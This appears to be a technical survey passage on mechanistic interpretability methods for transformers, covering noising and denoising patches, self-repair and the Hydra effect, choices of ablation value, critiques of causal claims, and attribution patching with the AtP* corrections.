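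Real transformers contain both AND circuits, in which one component depends on another, and OR circuits, in which components do the same job in parallel. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that receives both words then raises the logit of "Prize". If the corrupted prompts are random words, noising either the head or the neuron breaks the completion, but only denoising the neuron restores it. The model computed the neuron's restored value from the clean prompt, so that value already reflects the head's output. Denoising can therefore restore a behavior through one late component without revealing anything about the earlier components that normally feed it.

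*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) defines the interaction between a component and the rest of the model as the noising effect minus the denoising effect. It is −1 for each input of the OR circuit and +1 for each input of the AND circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked every attention head in several models by each effect. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.996 when the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names, but 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. With unrelated names, it was only 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. In GPT-2 XL, it was 0.10 on a task about completing years.

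In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, noising and denoising rankings miss different heads. The backup name movers have small noising effects because a negative interaction cancels most of their contribution, as in the OR circuit. Ranking heads by denoising avoids this problem but assigns almost no importance to the duplicate token and previous token heads, which matter only while other heads are also active. The effects of single heads also do not sum to their joint effect. Ablating all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, less than ablating only the circuit's 26 heads did.

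### Redundancy and self-repair

When both inputs to an OR circuit are active, a test of necessity misses them, because removing either one leaves the other, which is already enough to produce the output. In language models, later components can also change their behavior after an ablation and make up for part of the loss. The first known example was the backup name movers, which Wang and colleagues tentatively attributed to dropout.

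McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behavior in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and measured two effects for each layer. The direct effect is how much the layer's output adds to the logit of the model's top answer, with all other layers held fixed. The total effect is how much that logit changes when they replace the layer's output with its output on other prompts and let the later layers recompute.

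McGrath and colleagues expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because removing a layer should also damage the layers that use its output. For most prompts and layers it was smaller, and the two measures were only weakly correlated except in the last layers. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute more to the answer. They named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off.

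Part of the compensation came from MLP layers. Late MLPs tend to lower the logit of the model's top answer, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure. When they ablated an attention layer that promoted the answer, these MLPs lowered the logit less. In the middle layers, where the compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, nearly all the compensation came from reduced erasure, and a linear fit between it and the lost direct effect explained 92% of the variance.

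Erasure and backup have different implications for measuring a component's importance by ablation. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later MLP responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.3, but this is the correct measure of the head's net contribution to the intact model. The gradient is also 0.3, because it includes the MLP's response. A backup head, by contrast, starts working only when the main head fails. In the intact model the main head delivers its whole contribution, and ablating it understates that contribution because the ablation also switches on the backup.

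Attention heads in the IOI circuit compensate for the removal of the name movers in two ways. Normally, the name movers' output makes two negative heads attend more to the name and suppress it, and makes the backup heads attend less to the name. Removing the name movers therefore weakens the suppression and strengthens the backups' copying. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, attribute 39% of this self-repair to the two negative heads.

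Rushing and Nanda looked for the effect outside such narrow tasks in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024). They ablated single heads of Pythia-1B, an open language model, on a million tokens of its training data, and repeated the test on other models. They define self-repair as the part of a head's direct effect that the model recovers after the ablation. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of these models showed self-repair, though it was incomplete on average. It also varied so much between tokens that, for some heads with large direct effects, the direct effect did not predict the result of the ablation at all. On some tokens the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

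Some of this repair happens even if no other head or MLP layer changes its output. The final normalization divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length, and removing a head usually shortens the stream. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, of which one head contributes 0.5. Removing the head should leave 9.5, but if the divisor also shrinks by 2%, the logit ends up at about 9.69. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization alone restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, although they treat this as a rough figure because the individual ratios are erratic. They at first assumed that self-repair served a purpose in the model, but now think that many cases may be side effects of putting the model into states that no real input produces.

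Some opposition between layers also occurs without any ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that neighboring layers add to the residual stream as models process ordinary text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer in roughly the first two-thirds of the model partly reversed what the previous layer had added, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 means exactly opposite directions and 0 means unrelated ones). The pattern was absent early in pretraining and emerged later. Interventions confirmed that a layer corrects more when the previous layer writes more. Ablating a layer in such a model therefore also shrinks the next layer's correction, so the net effect is smaller than the ablated layer's direct output suggests. GPT-2 is one of the two families without the pattern,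 so this mechanism does not explain the backup heads in the IOI circuit.

### The choice of replacement value

Removing a component means replacing its output with another value, and the usual choices can give very different results. Zeroing disturbs normalization the most. For one head in a small Pythia model, Rushing and Nanda looked at the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most to the right answer. Ablating the head shrank the normalization divisor on 91% of these tokens when they substituted the head's output on unrelated text, 99% when they substituted its mean output, and all of them when they substituted zero. For another head, zeroing sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head had been helping.

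Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage caused by replacing an activation. The replacement deletes the information the activation carried about the input, and it can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. For instance, an activation taken from another sentence may carry that sentence's names, so later layers process a mixture of two sentences that did not occur in training. A measure of how much a model depends on a component's information should count only the effect of the deletion.

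Their solution is to look for the replacement that does the least harm. Write $M_A(x, a)$ for the model's output on input $x$ when component $A$ has the fixed value $a$ (here $M$ is the whole output, not a single metric). Optimal ablation uses the constant

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, L\big(M_A(x, a),\, M(x)\big)$$

where $L$ measures how far the ablated model's predictions are from the original ones. No other replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage on average. The proof is short. A random replacement does the average of the damage that its possible values would do as constants, and an average cannot be lower than its lowest member. Any extra damage from zero, mean or resample ablation must therefore come from spoofing, since the optimal constant deletes just as much information about the input.

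That extra damage is large. For the median attention head or MLP in GPT-2 small on IOI, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zeroing, 17.7% as much as resampling, and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. The choice of method also changed how components ranked. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with the one produced by replacing a component's activation with its activation on a matched prompt with different names, which they consider the best of the older methods when researchers can construct such prompts. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.828 for resampling, 0.825 for mean ablation, and 0.590 for zeroing.

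Optimal ablation also has drawbacks. Researchers have to find the constant by gradient descent, and the best constant for one component can change when they ablate others as well. It also makes redundant components look less necessary, because the constant is optimized to let the rest of the model compensate as well as possible. Optimal ablation is therefore better for measuring how well the model could have done without a component, which is what Li and Janson ask, than for measuring what the component contributes while it is working.

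They also criticize gradient scores, including conductance and internal influence, as inherently local and therefore unreliable in very nonlinear models. But *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) shows that two interventions on the same component can give conflicting results even in a linear model. It compares patching with weight ablation, which edits a component's weights so that the component can no longer write certain directions into the residual stream.

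In the simplest version of Khemais's example, the metric is $M = a + b$ and its sign determines the model's answer. Both inputs are −0.5 on the first prompt, so $M = -1$, and 1 on the second, so $M = 2$. Patching $a$ from the second prompt into the first gives $M = 1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, which flips the answer. Ablating $a$ on the first prompt sets it to zero and gives $M = -0.5$, which leaves the answer unchanged. By symmetry, patching either input is sufficient to flip the answer, but neither input is necessary for the original answer, even though nothing in the example saturates or repairs itself. The results differ because patching moves an input by 1.5, the difference between the prompts, while ablation moves it by 0.5, its distance from zero.

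The two methods disagree because they change the activation by different amounts, not because one edits weights and the other edits activations. Khemais proves that for a single component, ablating directions in the weights has exactly the same effect as removing those directions from the component's activation and recomputing the rest of the run. In this example, a gradient of 1 predicts both results perfectly when multiplied by the change in activation that each method makes.

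Khemais found a similar gap in a small transformer trained to look up values in a list. Patching one MLP's output flipped the answer in 85% of 20 test pairs, but the model still answered 57% of inputs correctly when the weights that produce that output were ablated. This disagreement is milder than the constructed one because the model's errors on the other 43% show that the component was far from dispensable.

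### What a successful patch establishes

Two position papers from 2026 argue that researchers often read too much into a successful patch. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) starts from Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions, which leads from correlations to the effects of interventions and then to counterfactuals about a particular case. Patching provides evidence about interventions, so if patching a set of components changes a behavior, we learn that this patch can shift the output on the prompts tested. Papers often then call those components "the mechanism", which implies that the behavior needs them and that no other components could produce it.

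Recovering the full effect by restoring a component does not show that the component is necessary or unique. In the OR circuit, restoring $a$ recovers the full effect even though the clean run doesn't need $a$, and restoring $b$ works just as well. Joshi and colleagues recommend running both noising and denoising, as Heimersheim and Nanda had advised, which helps with necessity but cannot establish uniqueness. If one head passes a signal to a second head, which then writes the answer, each head can fully pass both tests.

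Joshi and colleagues also classify necessity as a counterfactual claim, which requires a causal model that specifies what stays fixed. This requirement is easier to meet for a neural network than in medicine, where nobody can treat the same patient twice under identical conditions. McGrath and colleagues point out that researchers know a network's causal structure completely and can repeat any run with any change. They can therefore test whether removing a component would have changed the output on a particular input. The result still depends on the replacement value and on whether later components are allowed to respond to the change.

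Joshi and colleagues examined how common such overstatement is by comparing the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. About half the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. One common pattern was to describe a patching result with "encodes" or "the circuit". Joshi and colleagues call their work a pilot study and attribute the problem more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable findings.

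*Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) lists three assumptions behind causal claims from patching. The components under study must account for all the causal pathways, the patch must not activate dormant parallel circuits, and the metric must reflect the property of interest. Self-repair threatens the second assumption. A large patching effect cannot confirm any of the three, since the effect could have passed through a pathway that the model does not normally use. Lin and Liu want papers to state such assumptions in a dedicated section, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

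None of the 30 papers in Lin and Liu's larger audit had such a section, but this is weak evidence because the coders read only abstracts and basic details such as titles and venues. Their smaller audit, which also searched the main texts, is more informative. None of its ten papers had a dedicated section either, although six discussed their assumptions in part. Lin and Liu chose these papers deliberately and do not claim that they represent the field.

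Practitioners had already answered some of these objections. Heimersheim and Nanda say that researchers typically claim only to have found a collection of components sufficient for the behavior, not the smallest possible circuit. They also point out that backups usually compensate only in part. If later layers restore 70% of a component's effect, the remaining 30% is usually large enough to notice. Rushing and Nanda add that finding a circuit only requires deciding which components belong to it. A few components matter far more than the rest, so even a large proportional error in their scores should rarely change that decision.

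These replies work best for averages over varied text, where self-repair is incomplete. On a narrow task it can be almost total, as it was for the IOI name movers. A search that relied on ablation would have discarded these heads, although they write the answer. Rushing and Nanda accept that self-repair can be complete in some cases, and that uneven repair may put borderline components on the wrong side of the cutoff. They suggest avoiding zero ablation, holding the normalization factor fixed, or patching individual connections instead of whole components.

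Another reply is to care less about mechanisms. Joshi and colleagues describe a "pragmatic" school of interpretability that judges a method by how well it does on measurable tasks that stand in for a real goal, and doesn't require a true account of the model's internals. They object that success on a stand-in task matters only if it carries over to the goal, which depends on ruling out internal explanations that would work on the task but fail on the goal. Lin and Liu are more accommodating toward researchers who see their work as engineering. Their proposal covers only papers that make causal claims, so a paper that only describes what happened under a given patch would not need to list any assumptions.

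## Attribution patching: estimating every patch from one backward pass

Attribution patching estimates the results of noising or denoising every component without running each patch. The estimate tends to be good when a patch changes the model's computation only slightly, but can be badly wrong when the change is large.

### The first-order estimate

Take the run that will receive the patch, and treat the metric $M$ as a function of one component's activation $a$, with everything downstream recomputing as $a$ changes. A Taylor expansion writes the effect of moving $a$ by the patch difference $\delta$ as a series:

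$$M(a + \delta) - M(a) = \nabla_a M(a) \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\, \delta + \dots$$

Here $\nabla_a M(a)$ is the gradient at the current activation. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the activation moves. Attribution patching keeps only the first term:

$$\text{estimate} = \nabla_a M(a) \cdot \delta = \sum_k \frac{\partial M}{\partial a_k}\,\delta_k$$

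The sum runs over the numbers that make up the activation. Suppose there are only two, the patch changes them by 0.5 and −1, and the slopes of $M$ with respect to them are 0.4 and −0.2. Each product is 0.2, so the patch is estimated to raise $M$ by 0.4. The estimate would be exact if $M$ were linear in $a$.

For noising, this estimate differs only in sign from the gradient-times-difference formula for input features. The sign flips because input attribution measures what a feature adds relative to the baseline, while noising measures the effect of returning the activation to the baseline. For denoising, the gradient comes from the corrupted run instead, since that run receives the patch. The choice of run matters because the AND and OR circuits had opposite gradients at their clean and corrupted points.

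### The procedure

To estimate every denoising patch for one pair of prompts:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store all activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt, store all activations, and compute $M$.
3. Backpropagate from $M$ through the corrupted run, and store the gradient of $M$ with respect to every activation.
4. Subtract each corrupted activation from the clean one, and multiply the difference by the gradient, number by number.
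5. For each component, add up the products over all the numbers that belong to it.

For noising, backpropagate through the clean run and reverse the subtraction.

Only $\delta$ depends on the replacement value, so the same gradients can be used to estimate the effects of zero ablation, where $\delta = -a$, and mean ablation. Nanda uses the zero-ablation estimate on attention weights, multiplying each weight by its gradient. This needs no corrupted prompt, so it works on any text, but it no longer isolates the effect of one detail in the prompt. On IOI, it seems to pick up connections that help the model recognize that a name should come next.

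The estimate also depends on where we read the activation. Patching a neuron just before or just after its nonlinear function has the same measured effect, but Kramár and colleagues read the activation after the function because the rest of the model is then closer to linear. Take a ReLU neuron whose input is −1 on the corrupted prompt and 2 on the clean one, and whose output adds directly to $M$. The patch raises $M$ by 2. If we read the activation before the ReLU, the gradient at −1 is zero, so the estimate is zero. If we read it after the ReLU, the activation rises from 0 to 2 and the gradient is 1, so the estimate is exactly 2.

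The choice of metric matters for the same reason. The difference between two logits is nearly linear in the final residual stream, whereas a probability depends on the logits exponentially. Nanda recommends the logit difference for tasks with two candidate answers.

### Origins in pruning

Researchers had used this estimate several years earlier to make image networks faster. Figurnov, Ibraimova and colleagues (2015), in *PerforatedCNNs*, computed a layer's output at only some positions in the image and filled in each remaining position from its nearest computed neighbor. To choose the positions, they estimated how much the training loss $L$ would change if an output value $V$ became zero:

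$$\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial V}\,V\right|$$

They summed this over all the values at a position, averaged it over the training images, and called the result the position's impact. Choosing positions by impact worked best for speeding up a whole small network, although a regular grid also did very well on one layer of a larger network.

In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) independently arrived at a similar score for choosing which feature maps (the outputs of single filters across the image) to remove. Ideally, they would have removed each map in turn and measured the loss, but VGG16 has 4,224 maps, and each removal can change the importance of the rest. They therefore estimated each map's effect as the absolute value of its gradient times its activation.

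The absolute value solves a problem specific to the training loss. Once training has converged, the average gradient of the loss is close to zero, so the signed first-order terms average out to almost nothing. Optimal Brain Damage, a pruning method from 1990, ignored them for this reason and used second derivatives. Molchanov and colleagues instead took the absolute value for each example before averaging, which prevents positive and negative effects on different examples from canceling. Kramár and colleagues do the same when they average attribution patching scores over many prompt pairs. (SNIP, a later pruning method, applies a similar estimate to individual weights.)

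These pruning scores are attribution patching with zero as the replacement value and the training loss as the metric. Gradient times activation is the same estimate with its sign reversed. It predicted single ablations better than conductance did in the tests by Dhamdhere and colleagues.

In February and March 2022, Nanda worked on the version for language models at Anthropic, where Chris Olah suggested looking at gradient-based approximations. Nanda published it in 2023. It differs from the pruning scores mainly in taking the replacement from a matched prompt, so the score concerns one chosen detail of the input. Nanda knew of no earlier work that used gradients to approximate such patches, but Kramár, Nanda and colleagues later credited both pruning papers with the idea.

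### Cost and additivity

The two forward passes and one backward pass take about as much compute as four forward passes, and the multiplications and sums at the end add almost none. Patching the heads of GPT-2 XL one by one on a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 passes, so attribution patching is roughly 30,000 times faster.

The advantage grows as the components get smaller, because the number of passes stays the same. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, so patching each one at each position would take about 31 million passes. The compute still grows with the number of prompt pairs, since each pair needs its own gradients.

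Scores within a layer are also additive. An attention layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores, an MLP layer's score is the sum of its neurons' scores, and a component's score over the whole prompt is the sum of its scores at each position. Researchers can therefore compute the products once and group them in different ways. The same rule applies to a vector that is a sum of other vectors, such as the residual stream. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy) uses a linear approximation of this kind to score the connections between components.

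The measured effects of patches do not add in this way. In the AND circuit, restoring both inputs raises $M$ by 1, but restoring either one alone does not change it. The estimates add because the approximation is linear, so their additivity is not evidence that the components act independently. The scores in a layer sum to the estimated effect of patching the whole layer, which may differ from the actual change in the output. Conductances do sum to the actual change when every path passes through the layer.

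Scores from different layers should not be added together. Suppose head B copies the output of an earlier head A, and $M$ equals B's output. A's output is 0 on the corrupted prompt and 1 on the clean prompt, so B's output and $M$ are too. For each head, the gradient of $M$ with respect to its output is 1 and the patch difference is 1, so the score is 1. Each score correctly predicts the effect of patching that head, but they sum to 2 although $M$ rises by only 1. The sum counts the same signal twice because A's gradient includes its effect through B, and B's patch difference includes the change that A caused.

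### Nanda's comparison on GPT-2 small

Nanda compared the estimates with measured denoising patches on IOI in GPT-2 small. They agreed well for attention heads' outputs, queries, keys, values and attention patterns, and for the outputs of whole attention and MLP layers, except the first MLP layer. They agreed poorly for that layer and for the residual stream, although even there the estimates showed roughly where the information was. Scoring heads at each position separately gave much the same result as scoring them over the whole prompt, since each head in this task acts mostly at one position.

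The estimates recovered the broad outline of the IOI circuit. But the comparison consists mainly of scatter plots for one task in one small model, and Nanda calls the project incomplete. *RelP* (2025), which proposes a different rule for the backward pass, repeated the comparison on the same task and model by measuring how well the estimates correlate with activation patching results. It likewise reports that attribution patching is less reliable for the residual stream and the first MLP layer.

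### Large activations and layer normalization

Nanda's explanation begins with layer normalization. Apart from subtracting the mean, this step rescales the residual stream vector $v$ to a fixed length, so only its direction matters. To first order, if we scale the result to length 1, a patch $\delta$ changes it by

$$\frac{\delta - (\delta \cdot \hat v)\,\hat v}{|v|}, \qquad \hat v = \frac{v}{|v|}$$

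The subtraction removes the part of the patch that points along $v$. The gradient assigns that part zero effect because it changes only the stream's length. The part at right angles to $v$ is scaled as if the normalization divided by a constant.

Suppose a stream has only two numbers, (10, 0), and let $M$ be the second normalized number minus the first. If a head adds (0, 1) to the stream, the estimated rise in $M$ is 0.1 and the actual rise is about 0.104. If a patch instead replaces the whole stream with (0, 10), $M$ rises by 2, from −1 to 1, but the estimated rise is only 1. The estimate misses the effect of changing the first number by −10 because that change lies along the original stream, where the gradient is zero.

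In a space with hundreds of dimensions, two unrelated vectors are nearly at right angles. A single head's output is usually small compared with the stream and mostly at right angles to it, so normalization should do little harm to its estimate. A patch to the whole stream is large and can have a substantial part along the stream's original direction, so normalization can make its estimate less accurate. Nanda found poor estimates for the stream near the last layer, where he had expected them to be almost perfect because little except a linear readout remains.

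Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested this explanation. They replaced the varying divisor in each normalization layer of GPT-2 small with a constant, one layer at a time, and fine-tuned the model after each step so that it kept working. They then compared attribution patching with measured patches to the residual stream on 480 IOI prompts, using the modified model, the original model, and a copy fine-tuned with its normalization intact.

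Removing normalization did not make attribution patching more accurate. On a scale where 1 is the full difference between the clean and corrupted results, the total error in a layer was on average 0.026 higher in the model without normalization than in the fine-tuned copy, with a standard deviation across layers of 0.082. The removal itself had worked, because a simpler method that estimates each head's direct effect on the logits by treating the last normalization as fixed had an average error of 49% in the original model and none in the new one. Baroni and colleagues conclude that the errors of attribution patching probably come from other nonlinear steps. Fine-tuning may have moved some of the nonlinearity elsewhere in the model, but normalization alone does not explain the errors.

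The size of the change is still a plausible cause even without normalization. Replacing the whole stream at a position can move many later attention weights and neurons far from the values at which the gradient was computed. It also changes all the information at that position at once, and later components may respond to combinations of these changes. In the AND circuit, for example, the estimate for restoring both inputs together is zero, because both gradients are zero at the corrupted point. A patch to one head's output is less likely to involve such combinations if the two prompts differ in only one detail.

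For the first MLP layer, Nanda suggests a different reason. In GPT-2 small, this layer seems to act as an extension of the token embedding, and later layers use its output when we would expect them to use the embedding. Tokens are discrete, so there is little reason to expect a model to behave linearly between the representations of "John" and "Mary". The layer's output is also large compared with the residual stream at that point.

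These failures do limited harm because there are few large components, so each can be patched directly. Patching the residual stream before each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, at all 14 positions of the John and Mary prompt, takes only 168 forward passes. Kramár and colleagues left whole layers and residual streams out of their tests of attribution patching because exact measurement is feasible there, at least for short prompts.

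### Generating hypotheses

Nanda presents attribution patching as a way to find components worth investigating, with other methods needed to confirm that they matter. A researcher ranks all components by the size of their estimated effects and measures the top ones with activation patching. Components whose measured effects are also large can go into a proposed circuit, which the researcher then tests more strictly, for example with causal scrubbing. Causal scrubbing replaces activations with ones from other inputs wherever the proposed explanation implies this should make no difference.

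In this workflow, the researcher can catch a false alarm with one extra forward pass per prompt pair. A missed component takes far more passes to find, because nothing singles it out for checking. To be sure of finding it, the researcher would have to measure every component, which attribution patching was supposed to avoid. Kramár and colleagues therefore judge methods by the total number of passes needed to find and verify the components with the largest true effects.

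Even among heads, where agreement is good overall, attribution patching can rank important ones too low. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small has the seventh-largest measured effect on IOI but ranks only 27th by attribution patching, which underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4. Checking the top 30 heads instead of the top 20 would find it, but would take ten more passes per prompt pair.

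A simple strategy is to measure the components with the largest estimates, which Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) consider a strong baseline in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*. They also found that the errors can be very uneven. In one test on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. But a component with a large error may not have a large estimate, so this strategy may never measure it.

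Nanda argues that attribution patching mostly fails where activation patching also fails. This is reasonable for a behavior that depends on two components together, since restoring either one alone has no effect and the researcher has to patch both anyway. Some errors may even be useful, as when attribution patching flags backup heads whose responses cancel out under activation patching. The argument is weaker for a component that feeds into a saturated function. Activation patching can show a large effect for such a component while the gradient is close to zero, which ranks the component so low that checking somewhat more of the top candidates would still miss it. Kramár and colleagues designed AtP*, a modified version of attribution patching, to recover such components.

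## Saturated and cancelling gradients, and how AtP* repairs them

Attribution patching can give an important component a score near zero for two reasons. The gradient may be almost zero at the component's current activation, or the component's effects along different routes may nearly cancel, so that a small error in one of them brings the total close to zero. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind, working mainly with noising, identified both causes in 2024 and built a correction for each into AtP*.

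### Saturated attention weights

An attention head turns its scores into weights with a softmax. If a patch changes the key at only one position, the weight on that position is a sigmoid, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the position's score minus a constant that depends on the other positions. Suppose $z$ is 8 on the clean prompt and the patch moves it to −2. The weight falls from 0.9997 to 0.1192, a change of about −0.88. The slope of the sigmoid is $\sigma(z)(1 - \sigma(z))$, which is 0.000335 at $z = 8$. Multiplying this slope by the change in $z$, −10, gives a first-order estimate of about −0.003, which is more than 250 times too small.

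The estimate is much more accurate for the reverse patch, from −2 to 8. The slope at −2 is 0.105, so the estimated change is 1.05, while the true change is 0.88. Large errors of this kind arise when the run that receives the patch is saturated.

An attention weight can also be saturated near zero. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a paper on interventions along learned directions, gives the rule that a small attention weight $\alpha$ becomes large only once its score has risen by about $\log(1/\alpha)$. For a weight of 0.001, that is a rise of about 7, which brings the weight to about one half, but the first-order estimate of the weight's increase is only 0.007.

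AtP* avoids the problem by recomputing the softmax exactly and linearizing only what follows it. For the query at position $i$, the corrected estimate is

$$\text{estimate} = \sum_{j \le i} \left(a'_{ij} - a_{ij}\right)\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_{ij}}$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the clean attention weight on position $j$, and $a'_{ij}$ is the weight that results from combining the corrupted query with the clean keys. Suppose the head chooses between two tokens, and $M$ rises by 1 for each unit of weight on the first token and by nothing for weight on the second. If the weight on the first token falls by 0.88, the corrected estimate is −0.88, which is exactly right. It would be wrong only to the extent that the rest of the model responds nonlinearly to the attention weights.

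The correction for queries takes little compute because the two forward passes already supply the corrupted queries and clean keys. Correcting for keys is harder, since each key affects the attention weights of every later position. Recomputing all of these weights separately for each key would take compute proportional to the cube of the prompt's length.

Kramár and colleagues use a shortcut to reduce this to the square. When one score changes, the log-odds of that position's weight, $\log(a/(1-a))$, change by exactly the same amount, so a single sigmoid gives the new weight. The other weights keep their proportions relative to one another, so if three weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a patch lowers the first to 0.2, the others rise to 0.48 and 0.32. The corrections for all queries and keys together take less compute than two forward passes.

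This repair covers only patches to the queries and keys themselves. The S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit, for example, act by changing the queries of later heads, so the gradient for their outputs still passes through the later heads' softmax and can vanish there. Averaging gradients along a path is a more general remedy for saturation, but it takes more backward passes.

### Cancellation between direct and indirect effects

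A component's total effect on $M$ is the sum of its direct effect, which travels along the residual stream to the final logits, and its indirect effect through later layers. With self-repair, the two often have opposite signs.

Suppose a component has a direct effect of 1.00 and an indirect effect of −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If attribution patching gets the direct effect right but overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 11%, it estimates the indirect effect as −0.999 and the total as 0.001, which is 100 times too small. If both effects had been positive, the same error would have changed the total only from 1.90 to about 2.00.

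GradDrop, the second correction in AtP*, disrupts the cancellation by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time. In a model with $L$ layers, let $M^{(\ell)}$ be the metric when layer $\ell$'s contribution to the residual stream stays at its clean value, whatever happens earlier in the model. GradDrop computes an attribution patching estimate for each $\ell$ and averages the absolute values:

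$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left|\nabla_a M^{(\ell)} \cdot \delta\right|$$

The divisor is $L - 1$ because blocking the component's own layer always gives zero.

If the model in the same example has 12 layers and the whole indirect effect passes through one later layer, blocking that layer leaves the direct effect of 1.00. Blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten leaves the faulty estimate of 0.001. The score is therefore 1.01 divided by 11, or about 0.09.

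This score is close to the true effect of 0.10 only by coincidence. In a 36-layer model, it would be about 0.03. If attribution patching had estimated the total correctly in the 12-layer model, GradDrop would have raised the score from 0.10 to 0.18. GradDrop can keep such components high enough in the ranking for someone to check them, but its scores are poor estimates of the size of their effects.

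Kramár and colleagues argue that GradDrop should rarely harm the ranking much. Most components' effects depend on only a few later layers, so blocking any other layer leaves the estimate unchanged. A score can therefore fall only slightly below the original. It can rise far above the true effect only if effects along different routes cancel heavily, which they consider possible but generally unlikely.

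GradDrop needs $L$ backward passes from the same clean forward pass. Reusing the gradients from above the blocked layer reduces this to the equivalent of $(L+1)/2$ full backward passes. For 36 layers that is 18.5 backward passes, which take roughly as much compute as 37 forward passes. Patching every neuron takes far more compute than this, while plain attribution patching takes only about as much as four forward passes.

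To check whether cancellation caused the misses, Kramár and colleagues divided the direct effect by the total effect. The ratio is 10 in the example above. For the three badly underrated neurons that GradDrop improved most in Pythia-12B, the largest model they tested, the ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The median for neurons with any direct effect was 0.77. The first two ratios fit the explanation well. The third neuron has no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between indirect routes, which this ratio cannot detect.

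### Tests on Pythia models

Kramár and colleagues tested the method on four Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They scored every neuron at every token position and, in separate experiments, every attention head's query, key, value and output at every position. The metric was the negative log probability of the clean prompt's correct next token.

Three of their tests each used a single pair of prompts. The first pair tests recall of a city's country, with Barcelona in the clean prompt and Beijing in the corrupted one. The second is an IOI sentence about Michael and Jessica, paired with a corrupted version in which a third person, Ashley, gives the drink. The third consists of two unrelated text fragments from The Pile, a large training dataset, and tests what happens when the prompts do not isolate any particular behavior.

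Two further tests averaged results over sets of prompt pairs. One used 120 IOI pairs built from six names. The other used 100 pairs in which the model has to choose between "a" and "an", with objects such as a boat in the clean prompts and an apple in the corrupted ones.

The AtP* paper measures success by the cost of verified recall, which is the number of forward passes needed to compute the estimates and then patch components exactly, in descending order of estimated effect, until the $K$ components with the largest true effects have all been patched. A perfect ranking would need only $K$ passes. If computing the estimates takes 4 passes and the lowest-ranked of the ten components with the largest true effects is in 300th place, finding all ten takes 304 passes, even if the other nine are ranked first.

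Kramár and colleagues compared attribution patching with several methods that use no gradients. One patches components in random order. Others patch blocks of components together and then search the blocks with the largest effects, or patch random subsets and infer each component's effect from the results. Attribution patching clearly beat all of them, and AtP* was even better at finding the last few components. Lowering the target to 90% of the top components showed that AtP* ranked only a small minority of them too low.

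For attention in Pythia-12B on the city prompts, most of the improvement came from the query-key correction. Many of the components that plain attribution patching had missed were queries and keys whose patches changed an attention weight substantially, as the saturation explanation predicts. GradDrop mattered more for neurons, where it greatly improved the ranks of the worst misses. But it looked worse in a summary that averaged compute over different values of $K$, because its extra backward passes bring little benefit when a researcher wants only the top few components.

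Plain attribution patching and AtP* were only somewhat less effective on the random text, so their success doesn't seem to depend on carefully matched prompts.

GradDrop helped less when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompt pairs. Near-perfect cancellation depends on the exact sizes of the direct and indirect effects, which vary between prompts. If a component has similar effects on 100 pairs but its estimate is zero on one, its average absolute score falls by only 1%. The query-key correction remained useful on these larger sets. Kramár and colleagues therefore suggest the full AtP* for single prompt pairs, the query-key correction alone for attention components over many pairs, and plain attribution patching for neurons over many pairs.

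These recommendations are for noising. AtP* ranked components notably worse when the true effects on IOI were measured by denoising instead, and the AtP* paper gives no satisfactory explanation. The paper also tests only one model family, and it evaluates how well the methods rank components, not how close the estimates come to the true effects.

### Bounding the effects still missed

Even with both corrections, AtP* may miss components with large effects. Exact patching of the top 1,024 components, for example, doesn't measure the effect of the 1,025th. Kramár and colleagues therefore devised a statistical test that puts an upper bound on the largest effect among the unchecked components.

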